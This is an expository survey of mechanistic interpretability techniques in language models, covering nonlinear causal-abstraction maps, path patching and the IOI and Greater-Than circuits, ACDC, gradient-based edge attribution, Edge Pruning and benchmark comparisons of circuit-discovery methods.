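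Causal abstraction usually requires each variable to have its own separate part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without this requirement, agreement under interventions doesn't show where each variable is. But the theorem already includes the requirement, which does little to rule out false hypotheses here because the variables are separated only after the map has rearranged the state.

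The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps with an invertible neural network. On IOI, the hypothesised variable was whether a sentence has the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". They patched half the dimensions at the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was essentially perfect in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, the equality judgements had seemed much harder to find with rotations in the third layer than in the first two. This difference disappeared with the nonlinear map.

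Sutter and colleagues couldn't always learn a map. For one algorithm in the comparison task, which stores the first object and then does everything else in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50%. When they used only 1,000 training examples, the map's accuracy on those examples exceeded 99%. This suggests that a map of this size could memorise a small set but couldn't learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

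### New inputs as a test

The main IOI experiment used new test sentences that could contain names from the training sentences. This test failed to distinguish the trained 410-million-parameter model, which had learned the task, from a random version, which hadn't. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random version. With the trained version, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

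Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) also argue, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, that the choice of acceptable maps is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. They connect this choice to an older problem in philosophy. Some accounts held that a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping links their states, and critics replied that almost anything would then implement almost any computation. The usual answer is to restrict the mapping, and the theorem about neural networks shows again why some restriction is necessary.

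Testing on unseen data works well for catching maps that memorise, but parasite features can pass this test. In another experiment, *Parasite Features* used short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a request for the sentiment. The map learned to make the answer depend on the topic, positive for entertainment and negative for food. Patching from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" should then make the model call the concert review negative, although both reviews are positive. On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, cross-topic patches made the target answer 37 times more probable relative to the other, on average. The map did not need to memorise anything, because Llama 3.1 8B already had directions for topic and sentiment that covered the new words.

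### Choosing how flexible the map should be

Restricting maps to rotations would reduce these risks, but it could also miss real variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite White and colleagues, who found that nonlinear probes recovered sentence structure from language models better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. They also cite Csordás and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store sequences in a fundamentally nonlinear form. The first result comes from probes, so it shows only that the information is present.

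Patching the whole plane of a circle that represents days transfers the day without a nonlinear map, although such circles, and helices for numbers, are sometimes given as further evidence that nonlinear maps are needed. The benchmark gains that Arad and colleagues reported for a nonlinear version of DAS don't settle whether such maps are needed either.

In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, an eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 steps. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

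They recommend deciding case by case and using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear variable. The experiments also suggest controls for more flexible maps. Finding a carry in Llama with a nonlinear map would be more convincing if the same kind of map failed on a copy of the model with random weights, and also failed when trained to change the answer by 7 instead of 10.

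## Finding a circuit by patching connections

A subspace that passes every control locates information at only one layer and token. It doesn't show which components wrote the information there, which later components read it, or in what order they act. The experimenter can learn this by finding the circuit, the set of components and connections that produce a behaviour.

### The model as a graph

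To look for a circuit, researchers represent the model as a graph. The nodes are usually the attention heads and MLP layers, plus one node for the token embeddings (the original token vectors) and one for the output. An edge runs from one node to a later one if the first node's output is part of the second node's input.

In a transformer, nearly every such pair has an edge, because each component reads the whole residual stream. Apart from a rescaling step, a component's input is therefore a plain sum:

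input = token embeddings + outputs of all earlier components

A head in layer 2 has an edge to the MLP in layer 11, although eight layers lie between them, because the head's output is one term in the sum that forms the MLP's input. An experimenter can change that term and leave the others unchanged.

An attention head uses its input to compute a query at the token that will receive information, and a key and a value at each token that could supply it. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the value is the content that the head moves. Many researchers give each head separate inputs for the query, key and value, to test whether an earlier component affects which tokens the head attends to or what content it moves.

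In GPT-2 small, the output node has 157 incoming edges, one from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs and one from the embeddings. Counted the same way, the whole graph has 11,611 edges if each head has one input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) split the heads' inputs in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and counted 32,923 edges.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues note in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) that two circuits can have the same components but different connections, so a list of edges specifies a circuit more precisely than a list of nodes.

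### Patching one connection

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output for everything downstream, so it can't separate the routes by which the change reaches the model's output. Path patching changes only what one component sends along a chosen route.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, which each add their output to a running total. After the first layer the total is A = x + f₀(x), and the final output is A + f₁(A). As an invented example, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the base input is 1 and the source input is 2.

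- Without a patch, A is 1 + 2 = 3 and the output is 3 + 9 = 12.
- Patching f₀ everywhere changes its output from 2 to 4. A becomes 5 and the output 5 + 25 = 30.
- Patching only what f₀ sends to f₁ gives 3 + 25 = 28.
- Patching only what f₀ sends directly to the output gives 5 + 9 = 14.

So 16 of the 18 points of f₀'s effect go through f₁. The effects of the two routes add up exactly here because the routes meet only in the final sum, but effects don't always add up this way.

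Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. The small network, which has four paths, becomes f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀. A hypothesis is a list of the important paths. These keep the base input, and all other paths get the source input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced path patching in their 2022 study of IOI, used a version with one sending head and one or more receivers:

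1. Run the model on the base and source inputs and save the output of every head.
2. Run the base input again with the sender's output taken from the source and every other head fixed at its base output. Record what now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the base input once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver computes normally.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

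Fixing the other heads in step 2 prevents the change from reaching the receiver through a third head. The MLPs aren't fixed, so a "direct" connection in this study can still pass through MLPs.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Their source inputs were the same sentences with three unrelated names. They write head 6 in layer 9 as 9.6, counting both heads and layers from 0.

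Wang and colleagues first patched the connection from each head to the output at the last token, which is the final "to" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three are the name-copying heads from earlier experiments, which they call name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, they computed what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

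Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched connections into the name movers' queries, which led them to four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John". These four heads attend mainly to the second "John", so an earlier part of the model must have marked it as a repetition. Two more rounds of patching, first into the values of the four heads and then into the keys of some of the heads found in the first round, led back to the early layers.

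The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before "went" is "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Find "went" through the previous token heads' record and pass on a similar signal |
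| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token | Read these signals and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token | Make up for the name movers when those are ablated |

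The S-inhibition heads' outputs carry two signals, the repeated name's identity and its first position. To compare them, Wang and colleagues built prompts that reversed one signal at a time and patched in these heads' outputs from those prompts. Reversing the position signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit on average. Reversing the identity signal lowered it only to 1.77. The heads' effect therefore depends largely on the position signal, which would be hard to guess from the model's answers.

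Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct answer as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the second "John", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

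Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. Ablating all three name movers barely reduced the logit difference, so they repeated the first round of path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and did not belong to another class. Only four of these normally behave like weak name movers. Two attend equally to both names, and the other two favour "John". Even head 10.7, which normally works against the right answer, helped slightly after the ablation. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, might explain this backup behaviour, but they didn't test this.

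Backup heads complicate the search because ablation, the tool for finding a circuit, changes which components do the work.

The circuit also leaves out most of what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of them took the logit difference to −1.1.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside circuit C is ablated, and let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M.

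**Faithfulness** is how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by itself. Wang and colleagues measure it by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the full model's logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's. The gap was 0.46 and the full model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

Mueller and colleagues use a ratio that also takes account of the score with everything ablated:

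faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure and ∅ is the empty circuit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model, −3.3 with everything replaced, and 2.1 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (2.1 + 3.3) / (3.5 + 3.3) = 0.79. Dividing 2.1 by 3.5 would instead give 0.60, so scores from studies that use different formulas aren't directly comparable.

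This ratio can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They report two numbers because whether a ratio above 1 is good depends on the aim. The area under the resulting curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well, while the area between the curve and 1 grows with any departure from the model, in either direction.

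**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. A faithful circuit can fail this. If nine identical components decide an output by majority vote, any five of them will reproduce it perfectly. Wang and colleagues' test is to remove the same set of nodes K from both the circuit and the model. For every K inside the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

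should be small. In the voting example, removing the chosen five leaves an empty circuit, while the model still has four working voters.

There are too many possible sets of nodes to test them all. For the IOI circuit, random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added one node at a time to widen the gap, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is clearly incomplete. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what was missing.

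A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, with a faithfulness gap of 0.1 rather than 0.46. An experimenter who looked only at faithfulness would therefore have chosen the smaller circuit, but it failed even the easier completeness tests.

**Minimality** requires every node in the circuit to matter. Removing a node by itself is not a fair test, because a redundant partner may compensate. So for each node v, the experimenter looks for some set K of other nodes whose removal exposes v's contribution:

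|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

should be large for at least one K. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, for example, also removing head 7.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24, a drop worth 19% of the full model's score. The weakest heads in the circuit scored only about 1%, which makes their inclusion a matter of taste.

Even a widely accepted explanation can score badly on such tests. The standard explanation of induction heads is that they complete repeated patterns. After "A B … A", they use a previous token head to find the earlier A, then predict B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote this hypothesis as a set of paths in a two-layer model. It explained 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss, where 0% means ignoring the heads altogether. Adding more paths raised this to 73.5%. For example, the added paths let the heads match longer patterns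 and let one head favour words that tend to recur, whatever came before them.

### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit took many rounds of manual patching and inspection. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The experimenter supplies the graph, a set of base and source prompts, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works from the output back to the input:

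1. Start with the full graph as the current circuit.
2. Take the node nearest the output that hasn't been processed yet.
3. Cut one of its incoming edges, by replacing what travels along it with the value from the source prompt. Edges removed earlier stay cut.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the current circuit's output, with and without the cut.
5. If the cut raises the divergence by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
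6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the node's other incoming edges, then return to step 2 until no nodes are left.

This example uses a graph with five edges and two components, A and B, where A comes first. Here τ is 0.05, and all the divergences are invented.

| Edge cut | Divergence before | Divergence after | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Remove |
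| A → B | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.70 | Keep |
| Tokens → B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Remove |
| Tokens → A | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Keep |

The result is a chain from the tokens through A and B to the output. Its final divergence of 0.05 is the sum of two losses that were each below the threshold. In a graph with tens of thousands of edges, many such losses can accumulate.

Suppose instead that A and B each send the answer straight to the output and either one is enough. Cutting one of these edges raises the divergence by only 0.01, so if we tested each edge separately against the full model, we would discard both and the circuit would fail. ACDC keeps one because it tests each edge in the circuit that remains after earlier cuts. It removes B → output first. Cutting A → output would then raise the divergence from 0.01 to 0.90, so that edge stays. The resulting circuit is faithful but omits B, or A if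 the edges are tested in the opposite order. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this with a tiny transformer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where a and b are the outputs of two heads and both equal 1. ACDC found only one of the heads.

The choice of KL divergence also affects which circuits the search finds. When Conmy and colleagues instead had the search maximise the logit difference on IOI, it could produce small circuits that did the task better than the full model they were meant to explain, with a logit difference above 15 compared with the model's 4 or so.

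### The Greater-Than circuit, by hand and by algorithm

The best-known test of ACDC uses a circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found by hand in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. The score is the total probability of the valid two-digit endings minus that of the invalid ones, and the model averaged 81.7%. In the source prompts, the first year always ended in 01. When patched with activations from these prompts, a component that normally favours years after 32 favours years after 01, including many wrong ones.

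Path patching to the output identified the last four MLPs (8 to 11) and one attention head. An MLP has no direct access to other token positions, so these MLPs must receive information about the starting year from other components. To find those components, Hanna and colleagues patched connections into each MLP in turn. For MLP 10, they patched both its direct route to the output and its route through MLP 11. They found seven heads in layers 5 to 9 that attend to the starting year.

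They then converted each component's output into logits to see which numbers it favoured. The heads favoured the starting year, 32 in the example. MLPs 9 and 10 favoured the years above it, and MLP 11 favoured roughly the first 50 years after it. So the heads retrieve the starting year and the MLPs do the comparison. When only the circuit's connections received the normal prompts and everything else received the 01 prompts, the score was 72.7%, or about 89% of the original. Swapping the two sets of prompts gave a score of −36.6%, which means the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit.

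In 2023, ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,923 edges for this task. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its types of component. But Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC left out about three quarters of them. This isn't necessarily a failure, because nobody had shown that each of the 262 edges matters. Conmy and colleagues got them by connecting every member of one group in Hanna and colleagues' diagram to every member of the next. Geng and colleagues count 235 edges for the same circuit.

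The result also depended on the settings. Conmy and colleagues varied τ and measured how well ACDC separated the manual circuit's edges from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Greater-Than, ACDC scored 0.85 with KL divergence but only 0.46 with the probability score, which had produced the 68 edges. They drew the underlying curves pessimistically, which lowers both figures, but the gap between them is large.

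On IOI, one ACDC run found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues found manually, but none of the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered the negative name movers too, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't reported. It is unclear whether ACDC wrongly included the extra heads or Wang and colleagues missed them, since the manual circuit is incomplete.

The nine-head run took eight minutes on one GPU, with a single input per head. Larger runs that kept over 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours, because ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests. Later methods estimate the effects of all edges from gradients. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

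## Faster discovery with gradients and learned masks

One backward pass computes the gradient of the output with respect to all of a model's activations, so an experimenter can estimate the effect of every patch without running each one.

### Attribution patching

Let e_b and e_s be the vectors that an edge carries on the base and source inputs, and let m be the measure, such as the logit difference. Patching the edge changes m by about

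(e_s − e_b) · ∇m(e_b)

where ∇m(e_b) is the gradient of m on the base input. This estimate is attribution patching. It treats the rest of the model as a linear function, just as w·Δ did for subspaces.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to every edge of a model, which they call edge attribution patching (EAP):

1. Run the source input and save each component's output.
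2. Run the base input and save the same outputs.
3. Run one backward pass from m on the base input and save the gradient at each component's input.
4. For an edge from u to v, take the difference between u's two outputs and compute its dot product with the gradient at v's input.

Because v's input is a plain sum, all the edges into v share one gradient, so step 4 takes little compute however many edges there are.

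*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, slightly fewer than Conmy and colleagues counted. Patching each edge separately takes 32,491 runs for one pair of prompts, while EAP takes the three passes above.

In the two-layer network from the path patching example, EAP underestimates the effect of one edge and gets another exactly right. Recall that f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its own. Switching from base to source raises f₀'s output by 2. The input to f₁ is 3 on the base input, where the slope of the square is 6, so EAP gives the edge from f₀ to f₁ a score of 2 × 6 = 12. The real effect is 16. For the direct edge from f₀ to the output, the slope is 1, so the score of 2 is exact.

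In a real model the errors can be much larger. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with actual patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice the actual effects. Yet EAP recovered the edges of manually found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Rough scores can be enough because they only have to rank the important edges above the rest.

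### Where the gradient is flat

Suppose a later component receives a number a and outputs the smaller of a and 1. On the base input a is 4, and on the source input it is 0, so patching lowers the component's output from 1 to 0. But the output is flat around a = 4, so the gradient there is 0. EAP therefore estimates the effect as −4 × 0 = 0 and discards an edge that matters.

KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge. The divergence between the unpatched model's output and itself is 0, the lowest value possible, so the gradient there is 0 too. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use other measures.

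Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's solution is EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input words matter. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs:

score = (u_source − u_base) · (g₁ + … + g_K) / K

Here u_source and u_base are u's outputs on the source and base inputs, and g_k is the gradient at v's input when the model runs on the token embeddings x_source + (k/K)(x_base − x_source). The paper uses K = 5, so the backward passes take five times as much compute as in EAP.

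In the example, if *a* changes linearly between the two inputs, its values at the five blends are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slope is 1 at the first blend and 0 at the other four, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is −4 × 0.2 = −0.8, compared with a real effect of −1.

A real patch changes one edge, while these blends change the whole input, so averaging over them isn't guaranteed to approach the patch's real effect. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's estimates weren't consistently closer to the real effects than EAP's, but they correlated more strongly with those effects on all six tasks tested, at above 0.8, and agreed better on roughly the top 50 edges. Averaging the gradients on just the two original prompts worked about as well on five of the six tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using the gradient on a second prompt, and little from the blends in between.

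EAP and EAP-IG differed most on subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet". EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG ranked highly. On IOI, the gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, whereas circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 0.8.

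Hanna and colleagues also found that overlap with a manual circuit is a poor test of faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the manual IOI circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%, and the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had 51%. EAP's success at recovering manual edges therefore doesn't show that its circuits are faithful.

### Two corrections for missed components

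In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use attribution patching to rank individual nodes by estimated effect, then patch the top ones to measure their actual effects. This removes false positives but misses any important node that ranked too low to be patched. Patching every node is impractical in large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes, because each neuron counts once per token.

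The AtP\* method corrects two causes of missed nodes. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is higher by 6, which gives it a weight of 0.998. A patch to the head's query changes the difference to −2 and the weight to 0.12. At a difference of 6, the slope of the weight is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change in weight is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, while the real change is −0.88.

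AtP\* computes the new attention weights exactly by combining the source query with the base keys. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of m with respect to them, so it treats only the part of the model after the attention weights as linear. It handles keys similarly. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a node raises m by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through one later layer, so its real effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the node drops far down the ranking.

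To prevent this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. AtP\* divides the sum, 1.10, by 11 instead of 12 to allow for the zero from the node's own layer, so the score is 0.10. The score equals the real effect here only by coincidence, but the node is no longer hidden.

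The second correction takes a lot of compute in deep models because it needs a backward pass for every layer. In one test on the attention nodes of Pythia 12B, the first correction produced most of the improvement. Kramár and colleagues also suggest patching random groups of the low-ranked nodes to get a statistical bound on the size of any effect still missed.

### From edge scores to a circuit

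The simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs so that components working against the right answer are included. But these edges may not connect. Take a graph with four edges:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Tokens → A | 0.9 |
| B → output | 0.8 |
| Tokens → B | 0.3 |
| A → B | 0.1 |

The top two edges are tokens → A and B → output. No edge in the circuit connects A to B, so A's output is unused and B receives only source values. Removing such disconnected edges leaves an empty circuit, as happened with EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement at 100 and 200 edges.

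Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search instead. It starts with the output node and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. In the example, it adds B → output first and tokens → B second, which completes a path from the tokens to the output. Every node it adds has a path to the output, but some may have no input and need to be removed afterwards.

### Training a mask over the edges

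EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if the rest of the model were intact, so they can misjudge edges that matter only in combination. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train all the edges together. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge gets a mask z between 0 and 1. The edge then carries

z · (value on the base input) + (1 − z) · (value on the source input)

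A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 patches it. Boundless DAS blends coordinates in much the same way. In edge masking, the base value comes from the masked run, so it reflects any changes made by earlier masks.

The loss has two parts. The first is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the masked model's. The second pushes the share of removed edges, s, towards a target t:

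λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Training gradually raises the target t and adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to strengthen the penalty while the target is missed. For example, with a target of 0.98, a current share of 0.90 and both λs at 10, the penalty is 0.80 + 0.06 = 0.86.

At each step, the method draws the masks at random from a distribution with a learned parameter for each edge. It stretches the values slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clips them, so many masks land exactly on 0 or 1 but the parameters still receive a gradient. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of masks that can switch off all of a node's outgoing edges together, because edge masks alone had trouble removing enough edges. At the end, the method compares every mask with a threshold, such as 0.5, to decide what to keep.

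They compared the methods in GPT-2 small on IOI sentences with 30 different templates. All the circuits kept about 3.4% of the edges, and each run used one H100 GPU.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

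Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, and only Edge Pruning did better than that. Its running time hardly grows because the number of training steps is fixed. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't include EAP-IG, so the table doesn't show how much a better gradient estimate would narrow the gap. The three methods were much closer on an easier version with a single template.

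Bhaskar and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama 13B, which has 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". They found one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with three worked examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
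| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The shared edges suggest that the model uses partly the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. But the circuits match the full model less closely than their accuracy implies. On its own kind of prompt, each circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 90% to 91% of the time, so some of its errors differ from the model's.

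The main drawback is memory use. Each component can receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store all those outputs separately instead of keeping one running sum. Finding circuits in CodeLlama took 32 H100 GPUs. Bhaskar and colleagues concede that the resulting circuits are still hard to interpret, even with fewer than 0.04% of the edges.

### Comparing the methods on a common benchmark

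The circuit track of MIB compares these methods on 11 combinations of task and model. The scores below are the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better. "Inputs" is the version of EAP-IG described above, and "activations" is a slower version that blends the model's internal states one layer at a time. "Learned mask" is uniform gradient sampling, a method from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that is related to Edge Pruning. Dashes mark runs that Mueller and colleagues found too computationally demanding.

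| Task and model | Random | Real edge patching | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI: Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| IOI: Gemma 2 2B | 0.69 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
| IOI: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Arithmetic: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
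| Object colours: Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Object colours: Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | – |
| Object colours: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – |
| School science, easy: Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| School science, easy: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | – |
| School science, hard: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | – |

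Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG with blended inputs as the best method on average. It leads only slightly on this metric, averaging 0.068 against 0.075 for plain EAP, and most of that gap comes from IOI in Qwen. It led more clearly on the area under the faithfulness curve.

Real edge patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. In a model with a known circuit, its scores separated the right edges from the others worse than random scores did. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples, since the method was so slow. It also measures each edge by itself, and removing many edges together can have a quite different effect.

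The score has a weakness for anyone who wants a small circuit. The area is measured over a linear scale of circuit size, so half of the weight falls on circuits with more than half of the edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5% would score about 0.03, as good as many entries in the table. Random circuits score near 0.75, as we would expect if they recover nothing until half of the edges are present and then improve steadily.

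### Ensembles and unstable edges

Three teams entered the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which Arad and colleagues ran on the same benchmark. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. One variant averages the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Another starts training Edge Pruning's masks from EAP-IG's scores. Their hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

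Compared with EAP-IG on blended inputs, the hybrid raised the area under the faithfulness curve on IOI from 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen. On object colours in Qwen, it lowered the distance score from 0.08 to 0.04. The team submitted only these three combinations of task and model, and neither model has more than half a billion parameters.

Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG but changed how they chose edges from its scores. Because an edge can help on some prompts and hurt on others, they repeatedly resampled the training prompts, recalculated the scores, and dropped edges whose scores didn't have a consistent sign. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which treats the choice of edges as a single optimisation problem.

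Dropping inconsistent edges improved the area under the curve in seven of nine combinations. The distance score improved in only three, by 0.01 each, and it worsened from 0.14 to 0.45 on object colours in Llama. Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping these edges acts as regularisation, which keeps the circuit from fitting accidents of the training prompts.

Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of edges. Their method did well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02, but did worse on the same task in Qwen, with a distance of 0.57.

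### How large should the circuit be?

None of these methods determines the circuit's size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) follows a common rule and chooses the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness. The paper studies whether models predict a noun for a person or for a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing, such as a storm. The paper measures this preference as the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things.

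Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs in which a model got both prompts right, which was 45% to 50% of the pairs for each of the four models (chance is 25%). They ranked the edges with EAP-IG, counting all the connections between two components as one edge, and tested circuits of increasing size.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness | Full model's faithfulness without the top 20 edges |
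|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.015 |

Qwen's circuit contains only 1.74% of the model's edges, by far the smallest share, compared with 7% to 13% for the others. But it has nine times as many edges as GPT-2's circuit. The percentage shows how localised the behaviour is, but the work of interpreting the circuit depends on the absolute number of edges.

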